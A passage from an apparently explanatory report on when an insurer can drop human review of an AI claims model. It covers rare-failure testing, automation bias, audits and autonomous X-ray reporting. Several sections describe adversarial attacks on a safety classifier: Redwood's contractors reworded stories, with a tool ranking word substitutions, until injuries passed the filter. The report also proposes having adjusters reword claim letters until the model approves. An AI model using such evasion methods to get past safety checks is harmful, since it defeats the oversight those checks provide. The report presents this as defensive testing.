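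The insurer can save much of the work by running the new version on the same 12,000 labelled claims, provided that none of them were in the training data. But each reuse weakens the test. If the insurer trains 20 versions whose error rates are exactly at the limit, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%. Picking that version and reporting its perfect score would be misleading. It is safer to choose between versions using one set of claims and run the final test on a fresh set.

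Finding and fixing errors also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the expected time to the next failure was about 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units, and the expected time to the next failure was about 1,054. Nearly 12 times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable, because common faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

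### Searching for failures

Testers can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried this in 2022 with a model that it had fine-tuned for one narrow job and wanted to be almost perfectly reliable. The project is still instructive because it closely resembles the insurer's situation.

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to keep injuries out of stories written by a language model, and treated every injury that got through as a catastrophe. The model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A second, much smaller model with 304 million parameters estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was too high, the software discarded the sentence and had the first model write another. They chose injuries because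 people can recognise them without special training, although no simple program can.

They began with 166,210 examples labelled by contractors, then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on what they found. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, aiming for passages that contained an injury but scored below 5%. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these to make 12,514 more. In the third, contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each one lowered the score. Training on deliberately difficult examples like these is called adversarial training.

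On ordinary stories, the filter cut the share of continuations containing an injury from about 2.4% to roughly 0.003%, according to an earlier version of the paper. The lower figure is based on a test of 100,033 passages, in which the filter missed two of 2,447 injuries. Its 95% interval runs from zero to 0.007%, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this probably understates the uncertainty, because the test may have missed a few failures that would have counted heavily in the estimate.

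But adversarial training had little to do with this success. The classifier reached a failure rate of 0.003% before it had seen any adversarial examples, and the final version's 0.002% was statistically indistinguishable. The success came mostly from the strict threshold. The filter rejected any passage with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury, which included about a quarter of the harmless passages. These rejections hardly mattered for stories, since the first model could always write another sentence, and readers found the filtered text almost as good. An insurer, however, has to handle every claim it receives. A threshold that rejected a quarter of its claims would send 25,000 of them to adjusters, at a cost of 100,000 dollars a year.

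Adversarial training did make failures harder to find on purpose:

| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The system failed on perhaps one ordinary story in 30,000, but someone with the right tool could still find a failure within half an hour. The tool helped less than Redwood first thought. An informal trial with one contractor had suggested a tenfold advantage, but later measurements showed less than a twofold one.

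After publication, one of the researchers used the tool to look for a more blatant failure and found one in about 40 minutes. A character is talking about patrol vehicles when his eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough for the sentence to pass.

### Redwood's own verdict

*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that the project fell well short of its goal of building a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. The team also regretted the overly positive tone of its first announcement.

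Redwood Research still doesn't call the project a negative result, because the team's choices could explain the failure. The classifier was small and never properly learned the adversarial examples. At an ordinary 50% threshold, it labelled over 99% of a held-out set of the tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, though most contained injuries. Because contractors had tried to push the classifier's score as low as possible, they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died the day before, which left few blatant failures for the classifier to learn from. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool, which let contractors repeat the same tricks. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks.

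This reading seems fair, because the project shows only that one round of competent but imperfect work didn't make a narrow classifier robust. A much larger model, trained on worse failures and updated more often, might do better. Redwood also thought many of the classifier's mistakes were failures of understanding, and today's models understand text much better than a small model from 2022 does.

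An insurer could copy the method at modest cost by having two adjusters spend a week on claims that the model rightly denies, rewording the letters without changing the facts until the model approves. They should look for the most expensive mistakes they can cause, which Redwood's contractors had no incentive to do. Any failure they find is worth fixing, but the search doesn't show how often it would happen in practice, because real claimants may never write such a letter, or thousands may copy it from a website once it works for somebody. The result matters most where claimants have a lot to gain and can try repeatedly. If the adjusters find no failures, the rule of three doesn't apply, because they didn't pick the letters at random.

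### Estimating rare failure rates with fewer samples

Measuring rare failures now takes considerably fewer resources than it did during Redwood's project. Much of the progress has been on models that write free text, which can answer the same request differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it answered each one 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

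To avoid taking so many samples, they use a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves often, collect its answers and then correct for the alteration. If $q(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ from the altered model and $p(x)$ its probability from the real one, the estimated failure rate from $k$ answers is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

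where $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are failures, and each was 200 times more likely from it than from the real model. Each then counts as 1/200 of a failure, and the estimated rate is 0.05%. In the experiments, this matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

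In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the real model, not the altered one. They keep shifting effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

The method closest to the insurer's problem works on fine-tuned models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the fine-tuning itself to make failures common. They compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each token before and after training, then push them in the opposite direction, past the original model:

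$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{before}} + \alpha\left(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}\right) + \text{constant}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the original one. Larger values undo the training more strongly. In the main example, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters writes code that compares two secret values, and an output fails if the comparison could leak information through its timing. At an $\alpha$ of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12%) failed. The researchers use the token probabilities of those failures to find how fast the failure rate changes with $\alpha$, then extrapolate back to the real model.

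If the rate fell fivefold with each step of $\alpha$, for example, the 5.5 steps back to the fine-tuned model would bring 12% down to about 0.0017%. If it fell only fourfold, the result would be 0.006%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the slope and on whether it stays the same all the way down. In practice, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, at rates as low as about one in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 labelled outputs, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. The worst underestimate was about an eighth of the measured rate.

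Reichherzer and colleagues tested only one base model, on short pieces of code and with fixed prompts. A program judged every output, which isn't possible for most insurance claims. The method also requires the token probabilities of both models, which an insurer can get from open-weight models but generally not from rented ones.

Repeated sampling matters less for a model that answers only "approve" or "deny", because the insurer can read the probability of the wrong answer directly. The uncertainty comes from the variety of claims. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by extrapolating from the riskiest inputs in a test to the riskiest in a much larger set. They find the probability $p$ of a failure on each input, take the ten highest values and fit a straight line to $-\log(-\log p)$ against the logarithm of the number of inputs.

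Suppose the riskiest claim in 100 typically has a 1% probability of a wrong decision, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10% probability. If $p$ is that probability, $-\log p$ has halved, from 4.6 to 2.3. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in claims, the riskiest claim in 10,000 will have a 32% probability of a wrong decision, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a 56% probability. The insurer should then expect at least one claim next year that the model is more likely to get wrong than right, even though the test contained no such claim.

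Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous information to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of the riskiest request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates can hide real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and misdirect auditing. The forecasts also assume that future inputs come from the same source as the test. For 20,000-dollar errors, a factor of ten is the difference between an error rate of 0.025%, where review breaks even, and 0.25%, where skipping review on 100,000 claims would cost the insurer 3.6 million dollars a year. Such a forecast can give an insurer a reason to keep reviewing, but the insurer would still need the 12,000 clean claims before it stopped.

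## Deciding how much human review to keep

An insurer that can't show its model's errors are rare enough will usually keep adjusters checking its decisions. The assumption in the running example so far has been that adjusters catch 80% of the errors. Recent experiments suggest that this is about right for simple slips but much too high for errors that look plausible.

### How many errors people catch

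People who check a machine's work tend to agree with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to about 45% among very experienced readers.

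Other researchers have measured catch rates directly. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write small programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied four radiologists who gave a second opinion on mammograms after either an AI or another radiologist had marked them.

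| Study | Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Miscopied digits | 82% |
| Beck and colleagues | Figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Beck and colleagues | Figure that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Hidden defect in code | 39% (28 of 71) |
| Sossavi and colleagues | Cancer that the first reader missed | 38% (20 of 52) |
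| Sossavi and colleagues | False alarm by the first reader | 49% (193 of 394) |

None of these reviewers were insurance adjusters, and Dissanayake and colleagues deliberately made the defects hard to see. Experienced adjusters may well do better. But people can spot a misread lodger clause only if they know the rules, and Beck and colleagues' workers missed errors that require such knowledge more than any other type.

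Reviewers who miss an error seldom suspect it. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants left a defect in place in 43 tasks, and in 34 of them they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent about 6 minutes on those tasks, compared with 11 on the ones they fixed. An insurer could watch for adjusters who approve claims unusually fast, though Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent and accuracy.

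### Why people miss more when errors are rare

Errors were common in all three experiments. Even in the mammogram study, a quarter of the first opinions were wrong, whereas an adjuster who checks the claims model sees one wrong decision in 50.

People overlook things they rarely encounter. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells without any AI. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because voting helps only if each person is right more often than not. A second adjuster may therefore add little if both have grown used to approving everything.

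Attention can also fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These are small numbers, but they suggest that a memorable mistake won't keep adjusters alert for long.

Some of the decline in reviewers' catch rate is rational. Lijo models a reviewer who stops looking once further checking takes more time than it is likely to save. As the AI improves, this reviewer spends less time checking, so the share of drafts that go out with an error stays the same. In Lijo's example, where a missed error takes ten hours to put right, that share is about 0.85%. The reviewer catches 92% of errors if the AI errs on 10% of drafts, 58% if it errs on 2%, and none if it errs on fewer than 0.85%, because checking is no longer worthwhile. So an insurer that measured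 its adjusters' catch rate on an older, worse model should expect a lower one on the new model.

### The cost of keeping a reviewer attentive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School developed a model in which the pay needed to keep a reviewer attentive rises as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a general version. In it, the reviewer is rational, cares only about pay and effort, and knows how often the AI errs. The company can't see the reviewer's effort and pays according to whether the final decisions are correct. Pay can't be negative.

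A simple case shows why this gets expensive. Let $a$ be what a careful check costs the reviewer in effort, and $B$ the bonus for each correct final decision. If the model's error rate is $p$, a reviewer who approves everything is right with probability $1-p$. Careful checking with catch rate $d$ raises this by $pd$, so it is worth the effort only if

$$B \ge \frac{a}{pd}$$

If the effort is worth $1 and the catch rate is 80%, the bonus must be $12.50 per claim at a 10% error rate, $62.50 at 2% and $5,000 at 0.025%. The insurer pays it on nearly every claim, because nearly every final decision is correct.

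An insurer that had to pay adjusters this way would gain from review only if the errors prevented, worth $pdC$ per claim, exceeded the bonus. That requires

$$p > \frac{1}{d}\sqrt{\frac{a}{C}}$$

For errors that cost 20,000 dollars, the break-even error rate rises from 0.025% to about 0.9%. The claims model's 2% error rate is still above that, but if the rate were 0.5%, the insurer would do better to accept the errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers, lists accepting errors among the likely responses, along with delaying adoption or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

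Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the required payment rises as the error rate $p$ falls. For rules more elaborate than a fixed bonus, their lower bound on the payment grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. It roughly doubles as the error rate falls from 2% to 0.025%, while the fixed bonus rises 80-fold.

The assumptions fit piecework better than they fit an insurer's claims department. Adjusters earn salaries, most of them presumably care about getting claims right, and a manager can see whether they opened the policy. The evidence on bonuses is mixed. Beck and colleagues offered half their workers a bonus and found no meaningful effect, but the bonus was only £0.75 and only the top 10% could earn it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses aimed at cases where human judgement adds the most improved results but also increased mental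 load, and people completed fewer tasks.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. On a small random share $\rho$ of claims, the software deliberately shows the adjuster a wrong decision, and the insurer pays a bonus $b$ if the adjuster corrects it. Careful checking is then worthwhile for the adjuster if $\rho d b \ge a$, whatever the model's own error rate. If 2% of claims contain a planted error, the bonus must again be 62.50 dollars, but the insurer pays it only when an adjuster catches a planted error, which averages 1 dollar per claim.

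Planted errors are useful even without a bonus, because they let the insurer measure what share of errors its adjusters catch. If adjusters catch 160 of 200, the true rate is probably between 74% and 86%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, so the model's own past mistakes are a good source. The software must restore the right decision before anything reaches a claimant.

### What else helps reviewers

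Warning people about AI errors doesn't seem to be enough to keep them from being misled. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictional patients after taking a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians who received only correct suggestions scored 84.9%. Those who received wrong suggestions for three of the six patients scored 73.3%.

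Pointing people to the doubtful cases works better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this on 72 physicians, again with errors in half the suggestions. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on the average judgement of three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited the relevant evidence in court filings raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 points and cut their review time by over a quarter. An insurer could show adjusters the policy clause and the part of the letter that the decision depends on.

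Feedback seems to help too. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out, although practice may explain some of the improvement. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment in which 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. Workers missed fewer of the cancerous cells when half of the practice images with feedback showed cancer, instead of 20%, but they also raised more false alarms.

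Who does the checking also matters. Beck and colleagues' best reviewers were sceptical of AI, although they also rejected more correct figures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, but it is a position paper, so it doesn't show how much these measures would help.

### The break-even rate if adjusters catch only 20%

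If the adjusters catch only one error in five, far fewer than the insurer hoped, the formula $r/(dC)$ gives break-even rates four times as high as before.

| | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even error rate, 50-dollar errors | 10% | 40% |
| Break-even error rate, 20,000-dollar errors | 0.025% | 0.1% |
| Cost per error above which review pays at a 2% error rate | 250 dollars | 1,000 dollars |
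| Yearly saving from review, 20,000-dollar errors | 31.6 million dollars | 7.6 million dollars |

For the expensive claims, even this poor review saves 20 times what it costs, so a low catch rate is a reason to drop review only where errors cost much less. But human review doesn't make the expensive claims safe, since 1,600 of the 2,000 errors still take effect.

If adjusters also wrongly overturn 0.5% of correct decisions, as in the earlier example, the break-even error rate for 20,000-dollar errors rises from 0.65% to 2.5%. Reviewing a model with a 2% error rate would then do more harm than good, because adjusters would fix 400 errors a year and create 490. The 0.5% assumption isn't pessimistic. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers overturned 68 of 1,314 correct first opinions, or about 5%, though their cases were unusually difficult and many of the changes were precautionary.

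This is the only version of the objection that defeats the case for review even when the stakes are high, but a second adjuster could address it by confirming each change before it takes effect. With only 890 changes a year, that would cost under 4,000 dollars.

### Comparing the options

Adjusters could use their time in ways other than checking every claim. These alternatives catch different errors, so an insurer will probably want to use more than one of them.

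| Option | Approximate yearly cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every claim | 400,000 dollars | Visible errors of any kind, before they take effect | Whatever tired or misinformed adjusters overlook |
| Review of 5,000 house claims | 20,000 dollars | Most of the costliest errors, if adjusters are attentive | Cheap errors, and costly ones in claims that look cheap |
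| Independent automated check, with adjusters reviewing its flags | 13,000 dollars plus computing | Contradictions, wrong amounts and misapplied rules | Missing facts, and mistakes that both systems make |
| One-week delay before a denial takes effect | Little money, but claimants wait | Wrongful denials that claimants dispute | Wrongful approvals, and denials that nobody disputes |
| Audit of 300 claims a month | 14,400 dollars | A rise in common errors | Nearly all individual errors, and rare types of error |

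Reviewing only high-cost claims is worthwhile even if the adjusters miss most errors. In the earlier example, 5,000 house claims contained 20 errors that cost 20,000 dollars each. Catching a fifth of them saves 80,000 dollars, four times the cost of the review.

The automated check can be a second model, preferably from a different family and with different training data. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would matter a great deal to an insurer. Results also vary by system. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three of the better systems caught 57 to 73% of subtle planted errors, while the weakest caught under 5% of even blatant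 ones.

Suppose the insurer's checker flags 60% of the model's errors and mistakenly flags 2% of its correct decisions. Adjusters then review 3,160 claims for about $12,600, and the model has decided 1,200 of those wrongly. If the adjusters catch 80% of these errors, they fix 960, as many as they would by reviewing the 10,000 claims on which the model is least confident. They would also find it easier to stay alert, because more than a third of the decisions they see are wrong.

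*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the food-assistance simulation, makes a similar comparison. Searching cases ranked by statistical risk cost about seven times as much as combining the risk scores with AI flags. The result depends on assumptions about a system nobody has built, including that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and searching part of a case takes 10. The simulation also assumes that the AI can't detect income the applicant never reported. An insurer's checker would have the same trouble detecting a lodger the claimant doesn't mention.

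*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that an AI judge's ratings of answers to patients came close to physicians' ratings, but warns that when one AI evaluates another, their errors may be correlated. Planted errors can test the AI checker just as they test adjusters.

A delay works only if the affected person can tell that something is wrong. If 1,000 of the 2,000 errors are wrongful denials and half of those claimants object within the week, the insurer can correct up to 500 errors before they do much harm. Hardly anyone will object to a wrongful approval. Delaying urgent payments also causes harm, so it makes more sense to pay approvals at once and hold only the denials.

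### What a monthly audit can detect

An audit of 300 random claims a month costs 14,400 dollars a year at 4 dollars a check. At a 2% error rate, auditors should find about six errors a month. The insurer needs an alarm threshold high enough that ordinary variation seldom reaches it. If the threshold is 11 errors, the chance of an alarm in any month is

$$\Pr(X\ge 11)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{300}{k}p^k(1-p)^{300-k}$$

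where $X$ is the number of errors in the sample and $p$ is the current error rate.

| True error rate | Errors expected in 300 claims | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | About 4% |
| 3% | 9 | About 29% |
| 4% | 12 | About 65% |
| 6% | 18 | About 97% |

The insurer will get a false alarm about once every two years. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the audit will probably detect it in the first month and has about a 96% chance of detecting it within three. Each month of delay adds 167 errors. These would cost about $8,300 in total at $50 each, which the insurer can accept, but $3.3 million at $20,000 each, so an audit alone is too slow for the expensive claims.

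A month's audit sample has only about a 7% chance of containing an error that occurs once in 4,000 claims, so auditors would wait 13 months on average to see one. If this type of error became ten times as common, the overall error rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.2%, and the chance of an alarm from 4% to 7.5%. At 20,000 dollars each, the additional errors would cost the insurer 4.5 million dollars a year.

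A separate alarm for serious errors helps. If a single 20,000-dollar error in the sample triggers it, the alarm would go off in about 53% of months after the tenfold increase, compared with 7% before. Even before the increase, each alarm would mean the insurer had found a real error worth investigating.

All these figures assume that auditors find every error in the sample. If they catch 80%, the audit detects a rise to 4% in about 37% of months instead of 65%. If they catch 20%, it almost never detects the rise. Auditors should therefore decide each claim themselves before they see the model's decision. That takes longer than an ordinary check, but even at $20 a claim the audit costs only $72,000 a year.

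To audit payments in the American food-assistance programme, states draw a random sample of households each month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information, so they can find errors that the original files don't reveal.

### Withdrawing review in stages

The insurer should begin by having the model and its adjusters decide the same claims. Only the adjusters' decisions take effect, and the adjusters don't see the model's. A senior adjuster settles the disagreements and also checks some claims where the two agree, since both may be wrong. The insurer can then compare the model's error rate with that of the adjusters it would replace.

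How long this takes depends on the cost of an error. If the insurer found six errors in 300 windscreen claims, it could be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 4%, well under the 10% break-even rate for 50-dollar errors. For 20,000-dollar errors, the insurer still needs 12,000 claims without an error.

Next, the model makes the decisions and adjusters review every one, including some with planted errors. After a month or two, the insurer can replace the assumed 80% catch rate with a measured one, and it will also know how often adjusters overturn correct decisions. It should then recalculate the break-even rate for each type of claim.

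Where the law doesn't require a person to decide, the insurer can then stop reviewing the cheapest claims. It might start with a random tenth of windscreen claims and keep reviewing the rest for comparison. If the audit shows nothing unusual after three months, the insurer can stop reviewing the rest too, then move on to the next cheapest type. House-fire claims may always need human review.

The insurer should write down what will restore review before it releases anything:

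- 11 or more errors in a month's audit
- any 20,000-dollar error in the audit
- a jump in complaints or successful appeals
- new policy wording, a new region or an unfamiliar kind of damage
- retraining, a new base model or a change to the prompt

It should also name someone who can restore review without asking the manager whose budget benefits from the savings. Otherwise people will be tempted to explain an alarm away. When the audit alarm sounds, adjusters immediately resume reviewing that type of claim and check another 300 of the model's decisions. If the alarm is false, a week of reviewing all claims will have cost about $7,700.

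Restoring review also requires adjusters who can still do the work. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how this skill fades when people learn mainly from the AI's failures. The share of cases that they must work on themselves to keep their skill constant is

$$h_{\min}=\frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi+\gamma}$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ is how fast people learn from failures and $\gamma$ is how fast unused skill fades. If $\varphi$ is 50 times $\gamma$, they must work on half of the cases themselves at a 2% failure rate, and on 91% at 0.2%. These values are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them for adjusters. An insurer can't have people decide most of its claims and still save much money, but it could keep a small team that decides nearly all of its own claims unaided. The same team could carry out the monthly audit and retrain other adjusters if review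 has to return.

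## Where AI systems already do a single task without case-by-case review

A few medical AI systems are already allowed to make some decisions that no person checks. They are the best evidence that an organisation can safely hand a single task to a machine. However, developers built most of them for one purpose rather than fine-tuning a general model. The software that reads X-rays and eye photographs was trained on labelled images and has only a few possible outputs. It can't write text, and patients can't persuade it to change its answer. Its successes are therefore weaker evidence about a claims model fine-tuned from a general language model.

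Language models that write medical reports have a less convincing record. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies, judged none to be at low risk of bias and concluded that the evidence doesn't support autonomous use. In one of the chest X-ray studies, 18.5% of the AI's reports missed something, compared with 17.8% of the radiologists'.

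### Chest X-rays

Chest X-rays account for about 40% of diagnostic imaging, and many of them are normal. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Software could shorten the queue by issuing a normal report without a radiologist when its confidence is above a strict threshold, and deferring all other cases to a radiologist. The software can't make a diagnosis under this arrangement.

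Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the software passes to a radiologist, and specificity is the share of normal images that it clears. A stricter threshold for clearing images raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Nash and colleagues report sensitivities above 99% at specificities of 28 to 67%, so radiologists would still have to read between a third and nearly three-quarters of the normal images.

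Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* reports results from a Danish study of nearly 2,000 X-rays. The software cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable images at 99.9% sensitivity, 47.1% at 99%, and 52.7% at 98%. Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% nearly doubles the work saved but misses ten times as many images that need attention. Lowering it further to 98% doubles the misses and saves little more work.

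*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) combines 11 studies and reports a pooled sensitivity of 97.8% and specificity of 94.8%. The 95% interval for specificity runs from 53.0% to 99.7% because results differed so much between populations. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the software is ready for clinical use, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low and five of the 11 studies as being at high risk of bias.

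The only large study under real-world conditions was done in Moscow by the same researchers who wrote the review. The software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 images, and only 290 of the cleared images (0.09%) were abnormal. But the study also reports no false alarms, and it counts 45% of the images as abnormal, while the review gives 1 to 20% as the usual range. The researchers may have counted as abnormal every image the software didn't clear, which would rule out false alarms by definition and make the reported specificity of 100% meaningless.

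The review also overstates how much work the software would save in hospitals. It lists 28% of images as sorted without a radiologist in a Danish study and 53% in a Dutch one, but these appear to be shares of the normal images only. The Danish software cleared 8.5% of all images. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) puts the reduction in workload in the Dutch study at 15%.

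### Why prevalence matters

Nobody rechecks an image that the software clears, so a hospital needs to know how many of those images are abnormal. Two studies in the review differ on this by a factor of nearly 100. *Post-deployment performance of a deep learning algorithm* (AlJasmi, Ghonim and colleagues) used X-rays from visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates, and *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues) used X-rays from patients at four Danish hospitals.

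| | Visa applicants | Danish hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,309,443 | 1,529 |
| Share abnormal | 1.5% | 72% |
| Sensitivity | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| Specificity | 72.5% | 28.0% |
| Images cleared | 936,252 | 130 |
| Abnormal images among those cleared | 749 (0.08%) | 10 (7.7%) |

The Danish software was more sensitive, yet the images it cleared were far more likely to be abnormal. Most of the difference comes from prevalence, the share of abnormal images in the whole group. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $\text{Se}$ the sensitivity and $\text{Sp}$ the specificity, then

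$$\Pr(\text{abnormal}\mid\text{cleared})=\frac{\pi(1-\text{Se})}{\pi(1-\text{Se})+(1-\pi)\,\text{Sp}}$$

If the Danish software kept the same sensitivity and specificity at the visa centres, 0.05% of the images it cleared would be abnormal. On the same assumption, 12% of the images the visa software cleared at the Danish hospitals would be abnormal. These figures are rough because, in practice, sensitivity and specificity also change with the patients.

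Poor software can also look safe when few images are abnormal. In an Indian study in the review, the software missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal images, or a third, yet only 0.1% of the million images it cleared were abnormal. If it had cleared every image, the figure would have been 0.3%. The visa software did much better by this comparison, since clearing every image there would have made the figure 1.5%.

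An insurer could make the same mistake when it moves a model between types of claim. Suppose a model approves 90% of valid claims and stops 95% of invalid ones. If 2% of claims are invalid, about 0.1% of the approved claims are invalid. If 40% are invalid, as they might be in a batch investigators already marked as suspicious, about 3.6% of the approved claims are invalid.

The 0.08% from the visa centres may be too low. The software was compared with radiologists' reports, so any abnormality that both the radiologist and the software missed counted as a correct clearance. In the Danish study, specialists who re-examined the images found that the original reports had missed 28% of the abnormal ones. If the visa radiologists missed the same share, and the software cleared all of those images, the true figure would be about 0.9%. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but some pessimism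 is reasonable because five of the visa study's ten authors work for Qure.ai, which makes the software.

### How serious the misses were

Only one of the ten Danish misses was critical. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* describes the patient, a 44-year-old man with chest pain, shortness of breath and very faint signs of pneumonia. The hospital had also reported the X-ray as normal, but a CT scan five hours later showed the problem. The software missed nothing among outpatients that the specialists considered remarkable, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

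One critical miss among 130 cleared images is a rate of 0.8%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

Radiologists' reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal images and 93.5% of the critical ones, compared with 99.1% and 99.8% for the software. Vasilev and colleagues treat results like these as evidence that AI is better, but Plesner and colleagues reject the comparison. Developers had set the software to put avoiding misses above almost everything else, and it failed to clear 72% of the normal images, whereas the radiologists called only about 8% of them abnormal. The radiologists could probably match the software's sensitivity by being equally cautious, but their reports would then be of little use. Of the 299 abnormal images they missed, 190 showed only unremarkable findings, which these hospitals don't routinely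 report.

The AI's misses were also often more severe for the patient than the radiologists' in the later Danish study, according to HCPLive. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists know the patient's situation and the software doesn't. For example, Nash and colleagues note that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Plesner concludes that the software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist just to maintain the standard of care. This looks achievable, since Health Imaging reports that at sensitivities above 95.4% the software had fewer critical misses than the original radiology reports. Similarly, a claims model with the same error rate as an insurer's adjusters could still cost the insurer more if its errors are more serious.

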